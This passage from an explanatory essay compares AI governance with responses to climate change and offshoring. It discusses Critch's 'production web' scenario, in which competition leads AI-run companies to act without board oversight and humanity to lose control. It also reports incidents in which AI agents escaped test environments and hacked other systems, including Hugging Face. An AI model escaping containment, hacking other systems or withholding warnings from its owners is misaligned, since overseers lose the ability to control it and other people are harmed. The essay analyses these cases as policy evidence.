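The record mostly supports the argument's claims about the past, with exceptions such as spray cans and the ozone treaty. It is harder to judge how closely AI resembles the earlier cases and whether AI will weaken people's control.

### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines software that can do managers' jobs. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so almost all of them adopt it. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, forming what Critch calls a "production web", and replace their workers, who get generous retirement packages. Goods become very cheap. Boards of directors can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Regulators struggle to bring a case because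 American competition law mainly covers harm to consumers, who are doing well. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are dangerous, people depend on them too much to shut them down. The companies go on using up farmland, water and air until nobody can survive.

Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but some countries relax their rules to attract business. Those countries boom, and stricter ones have to follow or decline. In the fastest version, automated organisations build huge numbers of free houses, and give cars, yachts and sometimes new houses to homeowners who might otherwise campaign against them.

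The ending is the same each time, because competition to produce more drives the process no matter who takes each step. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and he soon rejoins them, so it can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member. The hockey players were in a similar position when they wouldn't wear a helmet alone but voted to make everyone wear one.

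A reviewer on the forum where Critch posted the story objected that it assumes companies always adopt the most efficient method. Large companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers may turn against one that automates, as some have. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, the historian Rutger Bregman writes that the payments company Klarna replaced 700 customer service workers with AI, then quietly rehired people because customers couldn't stand the chatbot. But those customers were complaining about bad service, and a better chatbot would satisfy them, whereas the companies in Critch's story serve their customers very well until it is too late.

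### Whether a loyal AI would warn its owners

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied to Critch in the comments. He asked why a company would end up harming its owners if its AI system was trying to serve them. He argued that a loyal automated chief executive would tell the board where the company was heading and help it bargain with competitors who faced the same disaster. One that kept quiet would not be loyal, so the real problem in the story would be a failure of alignment.

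Critch answered that competition would gradually weaken the AI's loyalty. At first the board meets the AI regularly to correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without meetings, even after the AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but a board that stopped alone would leave its company slower than its competitors. The boards are in the same position as the million buyers in the earlier example, each of whom saves $30 by choosing the harmful product.

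Christiano doubted that competition was strong enough to do this. An owner who spends part of her income on human welfare grows poorer relative to one who reinvests everything, but only slowly. Suppose everybody earns the same return, the average owner reinvests 99% of it, and she reinvests 95%. By the time the average fortune has grown 10,000-fold, hers has grown by a factor of:

10,000^(0.95/0.99) ≈ 6,900

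She has lost about a third of her share of the world's wealth. Christiano's rough figure was a half, but either loss is small given how enormously the economy has grown. The calculation assumes that nobody takes her property and that the machines working for her are as good as anyone else's.

Another researcher, Carl Shulman, thought governments would step in. He argued that a handful of governments control most of the world's economic and military power, and that their leaders would have a strong reason to stop the race if their AI advisers honestly told them it would kill everyone, including them. He expected them to act more as they have to avoid nuclear war than as they have on climate change, where leaders bear only a small part of the harm they allow. Critch was less confident. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their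 technology until it wiped out humanity this century.

A week after Critch's post, Christiano published his own story of AI going badly, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he described as similar to Critch's in many ways. In it, people watch their AI systems closely, and this works for a while before it fails. Critch puts more weight on competition and Christiano on alignment, but both stories depend on both problems, and solving either problem would make them much less likely. Climate change and offshoring are evidence only about competition, because neither was caused by machines that misled their owners about what they were doing.

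### Losing influence while getting richer

Kulveit and colleagues warn that people could lose influence over institutions even if no AI system turns against its owner. People influence institutions deliberately when they strike, boycott or vote. They also influence them without trying, because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. The paper argues that this unplanned influence matters more than boycotts and would disappear if AI did most of the work.

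US consumer spending is around 70% of the economy. If consumers withheld a tenth of it, they would remove 7% of all demand. If their share fell to 20% because automated companies mostly sold to each other, the same boycott would remove only 2%. People might not notice that they were losing influence, since they could be getting richer at the same time. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In a more severe version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

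Pensioners are a reason to doubt that people need to work to have political influence. They do little paid work, yet politicians in rich democracies are reluctant to cut their pensions. But much of the money for those pensions comes from other people's wages, so we can't tell whether pensioners would keep this influence if hardly anyone earned a wage.

Bregman makes a related argument that rulers who get their money from oil have less need to tax their citizens, and so less reason to listen to them. He names Norway as an exception, and it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. This suggests that countries would do better to secure people's political rights before AI replaces their labour.

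David Krueger, who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, makes a simpler comparison with climate change. He likens AI to a button that pays $1 million each time someone presses it, but also warms the Earth by a fraction of a degree. In another version, each press has a 1% chance of destroying the world. He answers people who think the market will favour safe AI by pointing out that the button harms everyone else even if it does exactly what its user wants.

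In the second version the user also risks her own life. American regulators value preventing one death at about $13 million, so by their standard a 1% risk of dying is equivalent to a loss of $130,000, and she should still take the money. The same risk to eight billion people is equivalent to a loss of about $1,000 trillion. After 69 presses, the world is more likely than not to have ended. The comparison leaves out the main point in dispute, which is whether each use of AI adds to a serious risk.

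### What writers on climate change conclude about AI

In October 2023 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said the world should take AI risk as seriously as the climate crisis. He suggested starting with a body similar to the IPCC, according to a news report reposted on Slashdot as *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis*. The UN decided in 2025 to set up a scientific panel on AI. Such a body can help governments agree on the facts, but the IPCC's experience suggests it can't make them act.

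Steve Newman was more hopeful in his 2023 essay for Second Thoughts. He pointed out that climate change also looked overwhelming in the 1970s, when the public would never have accepted the price of clean energy. Better technology later made stronger policies acceptable. Campaigners had spent years drafting policies and getting to know politicians, so they had detailed proposals ready when Congress wrote the Inflation Reduction Act. Newman recommended building similar campaign organisations for AI before anyone knew exactly which rules it would need. But Congress repealed part of the act three years later.

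Newman also listed important differences. Safe AI is unlikely to become cheaper than unsafe AI the way solar power became cheaper than coal. This seriously weakens the comparison, because cheap panels and batteries cut emissions among people who would never have paid extra for the climate. But AI safety should cost far less than replacing the world's power stations, cars and boilers. Delay also helps with AI risk, whereas in climate policy red tape now mostly holds up clean energy projects.

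Bregman thinks people on the political left now treat AI much as the right once treated climate change. He describes critics who first said AI couldn't reason, then that businesses had no use for it, and then that its revenue was a bubble. One of his examples is a widely shared report that 95% of corporate AI trials produced no measurable return. According to Bregman, 80% of the companies in that figure had never tried AI. If only 20 companies in 100 tried it and 5 succeeded, the success rate among those that tried was 25%.

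Bregman is right that critics have often underestimated AI, but an academic's bad forecast is different from Exxon's advertisements, which contradicted the company's own scientists. Americans are also less divided by party over AI than they became over climate change. Doubt about the science explains only part of the delay on climate, so persuading the doubters about AI wouldn't guarantee a law. Bregman opposes a moratorium because he expects companies to build in Abu Dhabi whatever they can't build in California or Texas. He wants governments to hire more AI experts, negotiate treaties and help democracies build their own data centres.

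### What economists conclude from the China shock

David Autor and Gordon Hanson, who measured the China shock, have compared it with AI. Their 2025 article *We Warned About the First China Shock. The Next One Will Be Worse* was mainly about Chinese competition in advanced industries, but they thought AI would probably cause the next big loss of jobs. To limit the damage, they recommended better unemployment benefits, training at community colleges and wage insurance, which replaces part of the income a displaced worker loses by taking a lower-paid job.

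AI could cause much larger job losses than offshoring did. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios that AI might raise US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. A rise from 4% to 10% would put about ten million more people out of work. That is four times the highest estimate of job losses from the China shock, in less than half the time. However, Amodei was giving a warning rather than an estimate from data, and his company benefits if people think its products are powerful.

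Early data showed a much smaller effect. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. That year, the Budget Lab at Yale found no clear disruption to the labour market as a whole. Both findings can be right, because few workers are that young. But AI has improved greatly since then, so neither result is much of a guide to the next few years.

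Other economists doubt that the damage will follow the same pattern. Mark Muro, Shriya Methkupally and Molly Kinder (2025), in *The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts will likely differ from those of previous technologies*, found that the most exposed places are cities with many office jobs, such as San Jose. An accountant who loses her job there has more employers to try than a furniture worker in a small town, unless AI has led all of them to stop hiring accountants. AI can also make workers more productive, while imported furniture doesn't do that for American furniture workers. Autor himself argued in 2024 that AI could help people with less training to do skilled work.

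The most useful policy lesson from offshoring may be about compensating workers who lose their jobs. The small American programme for workers displaced by trade never covered people replaced by technology, so workers who lose their jobs to AI would need a new programme.

### Seven ways to test the comparison

The speed of AI progress is the strongest reason to expect governments to be late. Bregman cites the research group METR, which found that in 2022 AI could complete coding tasks that would take a skilled person about 30 seconds, and by early 2026 it could complete tasks that would take 12 hours. Task length therefore doubled about every four to five months, whereas yearly carbon dioxide emissions took 27 years to double after the 1965 report to President Johnson. If the trend continues and legislators need three years to pass a law, task length will double about eight times before the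 law passes.

But AI's harms may grow more slowly than its abilities. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to transform society and to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast it improves. They also see a widening gap between how well it does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones.

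If they are right, governments have more time than the METR figures suggest, though perhaps not enough. American factories lost 18% of their jobs in the six years after 2001, while the government did little. Slow adoption elsewhere also wouldn't hold back a laboratory that used AI to build better AI. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously, but don't assume it would lead to superintelligence. They want institutional reform, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence. In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate campaigner makes a similar point, regretting that the climate movement spent years treating adaptation as surrender.

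**The number of producers** gives more reason for hope. Billions of people emit carbon dioxide, but only a handful of companies build the most capable models. By Bregman's figures, the US has 74% of the world's computing power and China has 14%. An agreement between the two countries could cover 88% of that power, whereas they produce less than half of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. This advantage may not last. Researchers at the institute GovAI, whom the climate campaigner quotes, warn that controlling which systems get built becomes less practical as more developers can build them.

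**Agreement among experts** is weaker on AI risk than on climate. Scientists can measure the temperature of the atmosphere, but nobody has a comparable measure of AI risk. This may matter less than it seems, because governments signed climate treaties long before scientists had narrowed their main estimate, and kept delaying action after they had. AI also has an advantage, since many of the people who build it say openly that it could be dangerous, while oil and tobacco companies spent decades telling the public that their products were not.

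**The benefits to users** make restraint harder. The campaigner points out that nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer, while AI companies hope their products will. But in 1965 no rich country could have managed without fossil fuels, which heated homes and ran almost every factory. Most people could still give up chatbots with little trouble. That will change as companies reorganise their work around AI, so limits would probably be less disruptive now than in ten years.

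**Rivalry between states** can be a bigger obstacle to restraining AI than to cutting carbon. A country that cuts its emissions alone may waste money, but one that stops developing AI alone could fall behind its enemies militarily. Competition also helped the climate when Germany and China each tried to build a solar industry, whereas competition in AI may lead companies to skip safety tests. Yet a government has a much stronger selfish reason to prevent an AI disaster than to cut carbon. If an American law lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save an expected 3.4 million American lives, so Congress would have reason to pass it even if it cared only about Americans. The US had a similar reason to cut CFCs alone. With AI, that reason disappears if a rival soon builds the same dangerous system, so a government's willingness to act alone depends on how far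 ahead it thinks it is.

China's record on climate is a reason not to assume that a rival will never cooperate. It refused binding targets for years, and the campaigner recalls that many activists saw it as a wrecker. It now installs more renewable power than the rest of the world combined. But it did this largely because it expected to profit, and it wouldn't gain a new export industry by limiting AI.

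**Reversibility** is mostly a reason for pessimism. Governments that acted late on the climate could still prevent further warming. A company can't recall a model once it has published the weights, the numbers that make the model work, because anyone may have a copy. In the worst case, as Newman points out, AI could kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from the mistake. Short of that, people can switch off a data centre much more easily than they can take carbon out of the air. Critch's story is frightening because people come to depend on the machines and so lose this option.

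**Visible early harm** might prompt governments to act in time. AI has already caused alarming incidents, including one in which an OpenAI system hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The campaigner expects the pressure from that incident to fade, because commentators soon pointed out that it happened during a test with the safeguards deliberately turned off. Neither Hurricane Sandy in 2012 nor Pakistan's floods in 2022 changed climate policy in proportion to the problem. The campaigner, citing the writer Roman Krznaric, argues that rapid change needs a disruptive movement and workable ideas as well as a crisis, and that AI safety lacks such a movement.

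A shock can also push governments the wrong way, as when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957 and the US spent heavily to win the space race. The public may also want protection from something other than a disaster. In an Anthropic survey that the campaigner cites, 64% of people worried about job losses and 27% about AI going rogue. Gradual disempowerment might never produce a single event alarming enough to start a campaign.

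### Two late responses are weak evidence

The pessimistic argument has a further weakness, which is that climate change and offshoring became examples because governments were slow. Suppose instead that someone had picked two risks at random, and governments had been late on both. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that they will be late again:

(late cases + 1) / (all cases + 2)

With two late cases out of two, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 3/4 chance that action in the next case will also be late. If we add the ozone layer as a case of timely action, the estimate falls to 3/5. But the rule works only for cases chosen without regard to how they turned out, so we can't use examples picked for their delays to estimate how often governments delay.

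Other cases suggest different answers. In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to halt certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. Scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February to agree on precautions, and the US government issued safety guidelines in 1976, only about three years after the first such experiments. By contrast, American doctors warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, but the US didn't finish banning it from ordinary cars until 1996. People also tend to forget the successes, because it is hard to write about a disaster that never happened.

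The cases are more useful for showing what slows governments down. The biologists worked in a small field that relied on public money and had nothing to sell yet. Only a few companies made CFCs, and DuPont expected to profit from the replacements. AI also has few leading producers, and some of them are asking for regulation. But their investors expect large returns, and nobody has a cheap replacement that would give customers AI's benefits without the risk.

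### Laws, pauses and promises as of December 2026

The European Union has the strongest legal powers so far. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, August 2026). The Commission plans to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report (December 2026).

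These powers took effect less than four years after the release of ChatGPT, while the first binding climate targets came 32 years after the report to Johnson. It is less certain that the powers will change what companies do. A 3% fine equals about 11 days of sales, which a company might accept to stay ahead. Some lawyers also argue that an exemption for research covers these tests, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026).

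The US has no comparable federal law. A California law that took effect in January 2026 makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, each of which would create a regulator that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast AI improves, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept growing at the pace METR has measured since 2022, it would be about 15 times as long by then.

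| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Binding on AI developers? |
|---|---|---|
| EU powers over general-purpose models | In force since August | Yes |
| California's reporting law | In force since January | Yes, but mainly requires disclosure |
| Three bills in Congress | Proposed | No |
| Anthropic's training delay | Announced 30 November | No, the company can end it |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Signed 9 November | No |
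| US–China talks on guardrails | No published terms | No |

People inside the industry have asked for stronger rules. In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it regulates. DuPont's support for CFC limits suggests that a company can profit from a rule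 that is also good for everyone else, but legislators still have to check that the rule benefits others as well as the company.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic would postpone the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The company has stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve. Both steps require the company to give something up, unlike signing a letter. But the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous AI by only two or three days. A company that pauses alone has the same problem as a lone boycotter, because its competitors can carry on.

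Agreements between governments could solve that problem, but so far they are vague. The Paris Call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines, and neither the US nor China signed it (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, November 2026). After meeting Xi Jinping in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but he gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). The US Treasury Secretary said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, November 2026).

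In September, the US and China announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply substantial computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). The rule is binding, but it slows China's developers and does not limit how fast American ones can go.
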